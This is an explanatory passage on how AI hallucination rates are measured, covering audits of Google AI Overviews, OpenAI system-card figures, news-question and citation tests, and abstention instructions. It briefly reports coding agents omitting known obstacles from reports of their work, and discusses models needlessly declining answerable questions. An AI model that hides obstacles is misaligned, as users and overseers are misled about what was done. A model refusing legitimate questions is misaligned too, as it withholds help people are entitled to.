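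Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers' software entered 55,393 trending searches into Google from a location in the United States. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into individual claims and compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. This test is more lenient than HalluHard's, because a claim needs support from only one of the cited pages.

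Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed, or about one in nine. The failures were of three kinds:

| Problem | Share of all claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | The overview names AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but the cited pages name only other sellers |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The overview describes the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages describe a flyby |
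| The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | The overview dates a film to 2024, as one page does, while another gives 2023 |

These cases vary in seriousness. The ticket claim may well be true, in which case only the citation is wrong. For the film, the model had to choose between two sources. The overview's own sources could have prevented the error about the Moon.

About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but more than half of the claims were unsupported in only 2.7% of them.

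The true rate is probably below 11%, because the software skipped social media and video sites that Google's model could read, such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. These sites supplied about 14% of the citations. If they supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. The true rate is probably higher than that, since many of those claims probably had no support on the skipped pages either.

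Live information caused a smaller distortion. Weather overviews take temperatures and forecasts from a data feed, and the software often fetched the cited weather page hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Only 48% of claims passed in the category that includes weather, but it contains just 128 of the overviews, so it has little effect on the total.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts. They agreed with all 60 failures and thought 2 of the 40 passes were too generous. But they worked from the same cited pages as Grok, so their check could not reveal support on a page that the software had skipped.

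Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter rules to subjects where mistakes can do harm. They also found that the credibility of a cited website had little connection with how faithfully the overviews reported it. Steering the model towards more reputable sites would therefore probably do little to reduce unsupported claims.

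## Error rates in everyday answers, and why published figures differ

Xu and colleagues could audit AI Overviews because anyone can search Google and read the summaries. Chatbot conversations are private, so only the company that runs a chatbot can sample what people ask it. OpenAI has published several measurements based on such samples for ChatGPT. Outside researchers have to write their own questions, and some have based them on the news, because a model can't have memorised that day's events.

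### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations

When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI measured errors on ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning real use of the product, with browsing switched on. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
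| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main (the fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

*GPT-5*, OpenAI's system card for that release (a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found), reports that GPT-5 Thinking had about a third of o3's rate of wrong claims. Its responses contained nearly as many correct claims as o3's, so it did not lower its error rate just by saying less. The fast version of GPT-5 made about twice as many errors per claim as GPT-5 Thinking. ChatGPT's users got a mixture of the two because a router chose between models, and smaller versions took over once users reached their limits.

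GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, or roughly one claim in every three responses, but only about one response in 21 had a major error. Most of the wrong claims must have been minor, or several must have been in the same response.

In December 2025, OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-5.2, in which a language model with web access checked answers to prompts representative of real conversations (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five subject areas tested, which included law, tax and current events. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), published the same day, reported that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers were free of errors with search, so 6.1% contained at least one. The two figures are compatible because the first is a percentage of claims and the second is a percentage of whole answers. OpenAI obtained the second at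 the model's maximum reasoning effort, which most everyday questions don't get.

The December test also covered the original GPT-5 Thinking. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 1.1% of its claims were wrong and 7.3% of its responses had a major error, apparently with browsing on. In August the same model's rates were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the first fell by about three quarters and the second rose by about half. The model may have been updated in between, since OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model in its comparisons, but an improved model should have lowered both rates, so the test had probably changed. For example, splitting the same answers into smaller statements would produce more correct claims and lower the share of wrong ones. Comparing models within one of these tests is therefore much safer than comparing August results with December results.

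### Conversations that users had flagged

In its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead sampled conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model.

In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* reported that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which gives each response more chances to go wrong. Read literally, the 23% also shows how hard these conversations are, since it means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were right. (OpenAI may instead have meant that wrong claims fell by 23%.)

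The next two cards also measured whether the model repeats the exact error the user had flagged. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged one. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer errors than Sol, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. It also warned that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as production rates.

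A sample like this gives new models a small advantage, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5*. It consists of conversations that an older model got wrong, and any other model, even one no better overall, will get some of them right. The advantage should be greatest on the second measure, because the older model by definition made every flagged error.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

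OpenAI has announced other gains only as relative figures. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

OpenAI reported errors in 6% of GPT-5.2's ordinary responses. GPT-6 Astra's rate is probably lower, since each of the three cards describes some improvement, but it is impossible to tell how much lower from flagged conversations.

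### Questions about the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on stories the BBC had just published. Each day they collected the top articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and the French-language service for Africa. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Each question was about a specific detail, such as which city was hosting the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The chatbots answered in the language of the article, with search on.

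Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The top two scores are too close to rank, especially since Gemini 3 Flash generated the questions.

People don't normally give a chatbot five options to choose from. When the researchers repeated the test on one day in April, accuracy across the models was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. The lower figure better reflects how people use chatbots, although few readers would ask for such small details, and BBC news is easier to find online than most local news.

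The researchers sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The chatbot failed to find relevant material in 38.8% of cases and misread a correct source in only 3.3%. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the model answered from English-language sources, which put the share at 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" and do not regard them as hallucinations in the usual sense, because the model repeated its source faithfully.

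Every model was least accurate in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all queries from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, so someone asking in India might get better results.

A separate experiment changed one fact in each question and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". For example, an article had cited the Center for Progressive Reform for the claim that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025. The altered question asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation", and 53% was among the wrong options. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored from 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.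 GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude detected the false detail in 78% of questions but answered only 46% correctly, so it often detected the error and still chose a wrong option.

Users do misremember names and dates, so such mistakes are realistic. But the researchers put one into every question, and nobody knows how often users make them in real conversations. The experiment measures how models respond to a false premise and can't supply an error rate for everyday use.

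The March 2025 test that found many invented and broken links from Gemini and Grok 3 used a less natural task. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism copied excerpts from ten articles by each of the 20 publishers and asked the eight tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address, in 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

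The tools were generally bad at declining when they couldn't answer, and the paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than the free ones did. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations. Some of the publishers blocked AI crawlers, so a tool that respected the block might have been unable to access the original article, and in that case it should have said so. All the products have changed a great deal since the test, which is now mainly of historical interest.

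### One model, from under 1% to 81%

GPT-5's hallucination rates vary widely across these tests. They are lowest on public tests that ask for long factual answers, where OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates between 0.7% and 1.0% for GPT-5 Thinking.

| Measure | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong claims, public tests of long answers | 0.7–1.0% |
| Wrong claims, ChatGPT prompts, December 2025 test | 1.1% |
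| Wrong claims, ChatGPT traffic, August 2025 test | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error, August 2025 test | 4.8% |
| Responses with a major error, December 2025 test | 7.3% |
| Wrong answers, multiple-choice questions on the day's news | 15.0% |
| False premises accepted, altered news questions | 64% |
| Wrong answers, altered news questions | 81% |

The choice of questions explains most of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Everyday questions can still be harder than test questions. In August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking made more than four times as many errors per claim on ChatGPT traffic as on the public tests, probably because those tests ask about subjects that the web covers well. On HalluHard, the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 38.2% with search.

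Search can matter just as much, and its effect depends on the question. For GPT-5.2 Thinking on ChatGPT queries, search roughly halved the share of answers with an error, from 12.0% to 6.1%. On FActScore, a public test that asks for biographies, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives GPT-5 Thinking a rate of 3.7%, compared with 1.0% with browsing. Search matters far more for news questions. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off for the US and Canada questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions.

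Published scores don't always make clear whether the model could browse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that can always browse, reports better results for o3 than o3's own card does. The model was the same, but the newer card reports its results with browsing.

Rates of dead links, such as those that Rao and colleagues measured, can't be compared with rates of wrong claims, because a sentence can be true or false whether or not its link works.

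### When the model declines to answer

A test also needs a rule for questions that the model declines. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the results of two small models on SimpleQA, apparently without search. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 Thinking mini answered 22 correctly and 26 wrongly, and declined 52. The older o4-mini answered 24 correctly and 75 wrongly, and declined one. Those counts produce very different rates, depending on the division:

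| Calculation | GPT-5 Thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong or declined, out of all questions | 78% | 76% |
| Wrong answers, out of those wrong or declined | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly better by the third calculation and worse by the other three. By the first, it makes nearly three times as many errors. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, uses the fourth calculation, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, but not how often its answers are wrong.

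The first two rows matter most to someone who will act on the answer without checking it. The first shows how often a question leads to a false answer, and the second shows how far to trust an answer when the model gives one. The third row suits a user who can spot wrong answers without effort and wants as many right ones as possible.

The main news test by Suzgun and colleagues did not allow declining to answer, so a chatbot that found nothing still had to pick one of five answers, with a one-in-five chance of being right. In ordinary use, chatbots might have admitted that the search had failed instead of giving some of the wrong answers.

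### The judge's own mistakes

In most of these tests, another language model grades the answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that its graders may make errors. Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are wrong and the grader catches all of them, but also rejects 2% of the correct claims. The measured error rate will be about 3%, and about two thirds of the reported errors will be the grader's mistakes. A grader can also miss errors, for instance by finding the same inaccurate web page that misled the model. At rates near 1%, a small difference between two models could come from either kind of grading mistake.

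Agreement between graders is only limited evidence that their grades are correct. For the news questions without answer options, Suzgun and colleagues used three language models as graders, and all three agreed on 94.7% of the responses. However, models that make the same mistakes would also agree, and the researchers had not yet compared the models' grades with human ones.

Even a simple answer key can mark a reasonable answer wrong. The BBC gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure is 4,096 kilometres, or about 2,545 miles. The two figures matched different options, and the researchers accepted only the option that matched the BBC's figure.

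Human judgement affects OpenAI's newer tests at an earlier stage, because users choose the sample by flagging errors. They can only flag errors they notice, so a wrong date in an answer about their own town is more likely to reach the sample than an invented finding attributed to a paper they never open.

### Why long answers contain more errors

A low error rate per claim can still mean that most long answers contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has about a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰). For *n* claims with an error rate of *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

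If 1% of claims are wrong, 18% of 20-claim answers and 63% of 100-claim reports would contain an error. For only 5% of 20-claim answers to contain an error, a model would have to get no more than about one claim in 400 wrong. The same formula shows how OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.2 could be consistent. At 0.8% of claims wrong, the rate Aigazine reports, an answer with eight claims would have about a 6% chance of containing an error.

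Real errors are not independent, however. If a model relies on a page about the wrong museum, its claims about the director, the budget and the visitor numbers will probably all be wrong. The same happens when a model accepts a false premise and builds the rest of its answer on it. Questions also differ in difficulty. If half of all questions have 1% of their claims wrong and the other half have 9%, the average is still 5%, but only about 52% of 20-claim answers will contain an error.

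The audit of AI Overviews shows the size of this effect in a real product. The overviews averaged 13 claims, and 11% of the claims failed. If the failures had been independent and every overview the same length, 78% of overviews would have contained at least one failed claim. The actual share was 58%. Part of the gap comes from differences in length, since a short overview has fewer chances to fail. Much of the rest probably comes from failed claims tending to occur together in the same overviews.

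Clustering affects how many answers contain an error, but not the average number of errors per answer. If 5% of claims are wrong, answers of 20 claims average one wrong claim each. Those errors could all fall in 5% of the answers, making every claim in them wrong, or each answer could contain exactly one. Readers therefore can't work out from a per-claim rate how many answers are safe to use. When errors cluster, a reader who finds one wrong claim in an answer has reason to check the others that rely on the same source.

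## What happens when models are told not to make things up

Many of the errors counted so far are answers to questions where the model should have said that it lacked the evidence. The simplest remedy is to tell it to do so in the prompt, and in one small controlled test this removed nearly all the errors. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions and put any evidence in the prompt. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the share of hallucinated answers from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

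### Fifty questions, with and without the instruction

Ten of the 50 questions have a clear answer in the supplied text, and the model should abstain on the other 40. The table shows how many questions of each type GPT-4o-mini handled wrongly. The gate is a separate program that can block an answer.

| Wrong out of 10 (GPT-4o-mini) | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
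| The text contains the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The text is empty or lacks the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two sources contradict each other | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The text is on the right topic but omits the answer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The question has no answer but demands a confident one | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without a safeguard, more than half of the errors came when the sources contradicted each other and the model gave one source's answer. Hintsanen counts this as a hallucination because the model should have abstained. Under the narrower definition it is not one, since a supplied source supports the answer. Without those ten errors, GPT-4o-mini's starting rate would fall from 38% to 18%. The instruction removed the remaining errors too, and it worked even on the questions that demanded a confident answer.

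With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each declined one of the ten questions they could have answered. With so few questions, the true rate of needless refusals could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. A model that makes no errors on 40 questions could still have a true error rate of about 7%. Hintsanen also wrote the questions specifically for this test and tried only one wording of the instruction.

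GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the three models, followed the instruction less reliably. It still answered two of the questions whose sources contradicted each other, and it got one answerable question wrong. In a second test, Hintsanen asked the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods, without supplying any text. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38.

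The paper reports a 100% hallucination rate for all three models on this second test without the instruction, but that figure means little. The scoring program recognised an abstention only if the reply began with the word "abstain", which a model is unlikely to write unless instructed to. The program also counted correct answers from memory as hallucinations, because the prompt contained no evidence for them.

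### The gate, and why it missed contradictory sources

Hintsanen's gate does not depend on the model following an instruction. It computes three numbers between 0 and 1 for each answer:

- **Agreement (*A*)**: the program asks the question three times and takes the share of replies that agree with the majority.
- **Stability (*P*)**: it rewords the question and measures how much the new reply overlaps with the original.
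- **Coverage (*C*)**: it measures what share of the answer's content words appear in the supplied text.

The gate then calculates a support deficit, *S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3, and blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55.

On its own, the gate left hallucination rates of 18% to 24%, much higher than with the instruction, but it blocked none of the answerable questions. Seven of its ten failures with GPT-4o-mini involved contradictory sources, and GPT-4o got seven of the ten questions with such sources wrong. In these cases the model picked one source and stuck to it, so its replies agreed with one another and used words from the text. Agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and coverage at least 0.26. Even an answer with the lowest value on all three would have a deficit of 0.54, just low enough to pass.

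The gate did much better on the 100 questions without text, blocking 98 to 100 answers from each model. This is partly because coverage is zero when there is no text, so an answer can pass only if agreement and stability add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The gate therefore blocks most answers from memory, including correct ones, and this test counted every blocked answer as a success.

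Hintsanen recommends using the instruction and the gate together, so that either can stop an answer. On the 50 questions, the combination did no better than the instruction alone for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and it reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's errors from three to two. But on the questions without text, it stopped all 38 GPT-3.5-turbo answers that the instruction had failed to stop. The combination takes about 22 model calls per question, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the model follows instructions poorly.

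### A wider range of unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar instruction on many more kinds of question. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, and others are about things nobody knows. Many lack an essential fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers made some of the questions themselves by deleting the facts from mathematics problems and keeping only the final question.

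They then added a system prompt describing when a model should abstain. Models abstained more often on the unanswerable questions, with no significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were justified).

But a model can have high abstention precision and still decline many answerable questions. In Hintsanen's test, GPT-4o abstained 41 times with the instruction, and 40 of those abstentions were justified. Its precision was about 98%, yet it declined a tenth of the answerable questions. Precision looks high whenever most of the questions are unanswerable. In ordinary use most questions are probably answerable, so a developer should measure how many of those the model declines.

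*AbstentionBench* also defines abstention broadly. A reply can count if it answers with a clear caveat or asks the user for the missing detail. That is reasonable for the dog's owner, who needs to hear that the dose depends on weight. But some of the improvement could come from models adding caveats to answers they would have given anyway. The language model that judged the replies matched human verdicts 88% of the time.

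Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. Part of their evidence is that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The intermediate steps often included doubts about the answer, but the final answer was definite. In some cases, the model made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem.

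The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones abstain far more often. GPT-5 Thinking mini, for example, declined 52 of 100 SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's results. Permitting a model to express doubt also helps little when it is confident and wrong. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found such errors in small open models, even on questions the same models answered correctly when asked more directly.

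### Telling an agent to report what went wrong

Recent evidence that instructions help comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent that can't complete part of a task, perhaps because a file is missing, should say so in its final report. Otherwise, the user may believe that the work is complete. The omission can mislead the user in much the same way as a hallucination, though it isn't one.

OpenAI reported in its system card that the two models it released in November 2026 were both "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz, 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

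This result complements Hintsanen's test of older models because it covers current models doing realistic work. An instruction can also improve performance more easily on this task, because an agent that has just failed to open a file has the error message in its context and only needs to mention it. When a model only partly remembers a paper, it has no such message showing which details are wrong.

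### What Anthropic tells developers

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, recommends several of these instructions. It first suggests giving the model explicit permission to say "I don't know", which it says "can drastically reduce false information". In its example, a developer asks Claude to analyze a report on a possible company takeover and to say if the report lacks the necessary information. The guide gives no measurements, but Hintsanen's results show that such a large reduction is possible when the evidence is in the prompt.

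For long documents, the guide recommends asking Claude to copy out the relevant passages word for word before it starts the task, and then to base its analysis only on those passages. It also suggests having Claude review its draft, find a supporting quotation for each claim and delete any claim that has none. Developers can also tell Claude to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge.

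Some of these suggestions do more than ask for accuracy. Having the model copy out passages puts the evidence directly before the analysis and lets a reader search the document for each quotation. An instruction to be accurate gives the reader nothing similar to check. The guide also suggests running the same prompt several times and comparing the answers, which is the idea behind the agreement score in Hintsanen's gate. Both methods can miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

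In October 2025, Anthropic's guide *reduce hallucinations* ended by saying that "while these techniques significantly reduce hallucinations, they don't eliminate them entirely." It advised developers to validate critical information. A copy from November 2026 lacks that ending but still opens with a warning that even the most advanced models sometimes produce incorrect text.

### "Use only these sources"

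*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) measured how many unsupported claims remain when a prompt restricts the model to supplied information. The researchers gave models a list of short factual statements and told them to write a text without adding anything else. The conditions were close to ideal, because the statements did not contradict one another and contained enough information for the task.

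In two of the eight tasks, the models could choose which statements to use, so they could fail only by adding something. These tasks were answering questions about long documents and writing very short summaries of news articles.

| Model and task | Unsupported claims | Texts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions about documents | 12.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, news summaries | 7.0% | 16.0% |
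| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions about documents | 18.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, news summaries | 9.6% | 23.0% |

Across the two tasks, about a third of each model's texts contained an unsupported claim. The summaries did better partly because they were shorter and so had fewer claims that could fail. A claim passes the test only if it means the same as one of the supplied statements, so even a harmless conclusion drawn from two statements could fail.

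The paper's best-known figure, that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs, comes from the other six tasks. In those tasks, the models had to include every supplied statement, and a text that left out even one counted as imperfect. The figure therefore includes omissions, which may matter to the user but are not hallucinations.

The main results from He and colleagues do not include the same tasks without the restriction, so they can't show how much the instruction helped. They do show that the instruction works much better on some models than on others. The researchers also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to stick to supplied statements. Its share of supported claims in the two tasks rose from 73.6% to 93.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 90.2%.

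One task gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers took biographies of famous people and swapped the names. One prompt, for example, asked for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. They scored each text from 0 to 100, combining the share of its claims that were supported with the share of the supplied statements it included. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0 on the ordinary biographies to 74.6 on the altered ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 83.5 to 23.7.

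Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 93.1 to 1.0 because it consistently refused to write the false biographies. Most people would not want a chatbot to present Wilde as a physicist, so the low score is hardly a fault. But it shows that an instruction to use only the supplied sources can conflict with what a model learned in training, and that the model sometimes follows its training instead. The realistic danger is a less obvious conflict, such as a new document with a different figure from the one in the training data.

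### Rules about citations

Instructions about citations can make answers look more reliable without improving them. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to answer each of 144 academic questions with a paragraph and references, without access to outside sources. They varied the request in five ways and collected 17,443 references.

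A program searched for each reference in two large databases of academic papers, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match. The title counted for 60% of the score, the authors for 20%, the year for 15% and the journal or conference for 5%. A reference with a score of at least 0.85 counted as real, and one below 0.60 as fabricated. The program left those in between unresolved. These are the results for the two stronger models:

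| Request | Claude Sonnet: real | Claude Sonnet: fabricated | GPT-4o: real | GPT-4o: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 15.7% | 23.5% | 28.1% |
| Five, from a given range of years | 11.9% | 34.7% | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| Eight, for a survey of the literature | 47.5% | 16.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| Five, with no claim to have access to training documents | 34.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 31.7% |
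| Eight, with all three constraints | 10.6% | 35.9% | 0.5% | 45.2% |

The limit on years did the most damage, although the models almost always obeyed it. Only 1.5% of Claude Sonnet's references and 0.1% of GPT-4o's had a year outside the range, so a developer who checked only the dates would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

Some of the decline probably comes from the years chosen. Every range ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less, so the models had to cite recent papers, which they recall least reliably. The instruction may have made the task harder without making the models less careful. Comparing these references with those from the same years in the unrestricted answers would help separate the two effects.

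The models may also have put false dates on real older papers. A reference whose only error is a year off by two or more would score exactly 0.85, so even a small additional error would make it unresolved. Under the year limit, 53% of the references from each of the two models were unresolved. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, across all models and requests. They judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and could not settle the other 15. The true rates of fabrication are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

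When asked for a literature survey, Claude Sonnet gave more references and a larger share of them were real, so asking for more references does not always lower their quality. The share of real references hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller open model. A survey may suit a model that can reproduce the details of many prominent papers on a subject, since it can list the ones it reproduces most reliably.

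Telling the models not to claim access to their training documents had little effect on the share of real references, but it made some models leave out more DOIs, which made their references harder to check. For Llama 3.1-8B, the share of references with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points.

None of the five requests tested a ban on inventing references. All asked for a fixed number, so a model that knew only two suitable papers had to list fewer than requested or invent the rest. The models nearly always supplied about as many as the prompt asked for. A natural next experiment would keep the limit on years but tell the model that a shorter list, or none at all, is acceptable.

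*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) found a similar trade-off in newer products, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3. Responses to prompts with stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while responses to prompts without such requirements more often had unsupported claims in the text. If this holds up, asking for citations moves some of the errors from the claims to the reference list, where they are at least easier to find. The study covered only 36 documents from four systems, about nine per system, so it is weak evidence about any particular product.

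HalluHard told every model to cite its sources, and these results suggest that the error rates it reports might have been different without that instruction.

### Stating a penalty for errors

A prompt can also specify the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 75%, so the model should abstain whenever it is less sure than that. For a penalty of *k* points, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1).

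An instruction to abstain "if unsure" doesn't specify how confident a model must be before it answers. By stating a penalty for wrong answers, a developer can set a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for film recommendations. But the model still has to estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate. Neither Hintsanen nor Zhao and colleagues tested a stated penalty, so their results can't show whether it works better than a plain request.

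### Whether the results carry over to web search

Most of this evidence comes from models that could not search. Hintsanen supplied the models with text, as did He and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues tested memory alone and left a comparison with retrieval to future work. These results therefore apply mainly to the last step of a search-augmented answer, when the model writes from evidence it already has.

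With live search, an instruction to abstain could also change what the model does before it answers. The model might run another search or open a page it would otherwise have skipped, which would make the instruction more useful than in Hintsanen's test. It might also give up after one poor search when a better query would have found the answer, which would increase over-abstention.

A fair test would ask a model the same questions with and without the instruction, with live search on, and would include some questions the web can't answer. It would record the searches as well as the answers, and count both unsupported claims and needless refusals. Repeating the test with a saved set of search results would show how much of the effect came from better searching and how much from more careful writing.

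Suzgun and colleagues' study gives one reason to expect a smaller benefit than Hintsanen found. GPT-5 accepted most of the false premises in the study's altered news questions, even though every question included the option to answer that it had too little information. However, listing this option is a weaker prompt than directly instructing the model to abstain, and the researchers did not test the same altered questions without the option.

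## Why instructions shift errors without removing them

In May 2025, OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, according to their preprint.

The model guessed the date even though the instruction allowed it to decline. Had it declined, the user still would not have had the date. An instruction can make a model decline more often, but it adds no facts and does not identify which of the model's statements are false. Hintsanen's instruction to abstain worked so well partly because the model could check whether the prompt contained the evidence. A model has no similar way to check a birthday that it recalls imperfectly.

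### Why training produces guesses

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces such guesses to how companies train and test their models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The researchers prove that this stage can produce errors even if every document in the collection is true.

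Their proof compares two tasks. One is to generate a statement. The other is to sort statements into valid ones and errors, given an even mixture of real text and random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting each statement to which it assigns a probability above a cutoff. The cutoff is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is:

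error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of two arises because a mistake counts differently in each task. A falsehood that the sorter wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the sorting test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, at least twice as much. The sorter can also wrongly reject valid statements. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the real text does. Valid statements can account for only a little of the model's probability there, because they are few and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must fall on falsehoods.

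Suppose a model is asked for a birthday that never appeared in its training text. With no pattern to learn, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The sorter therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as for picking a date at random.

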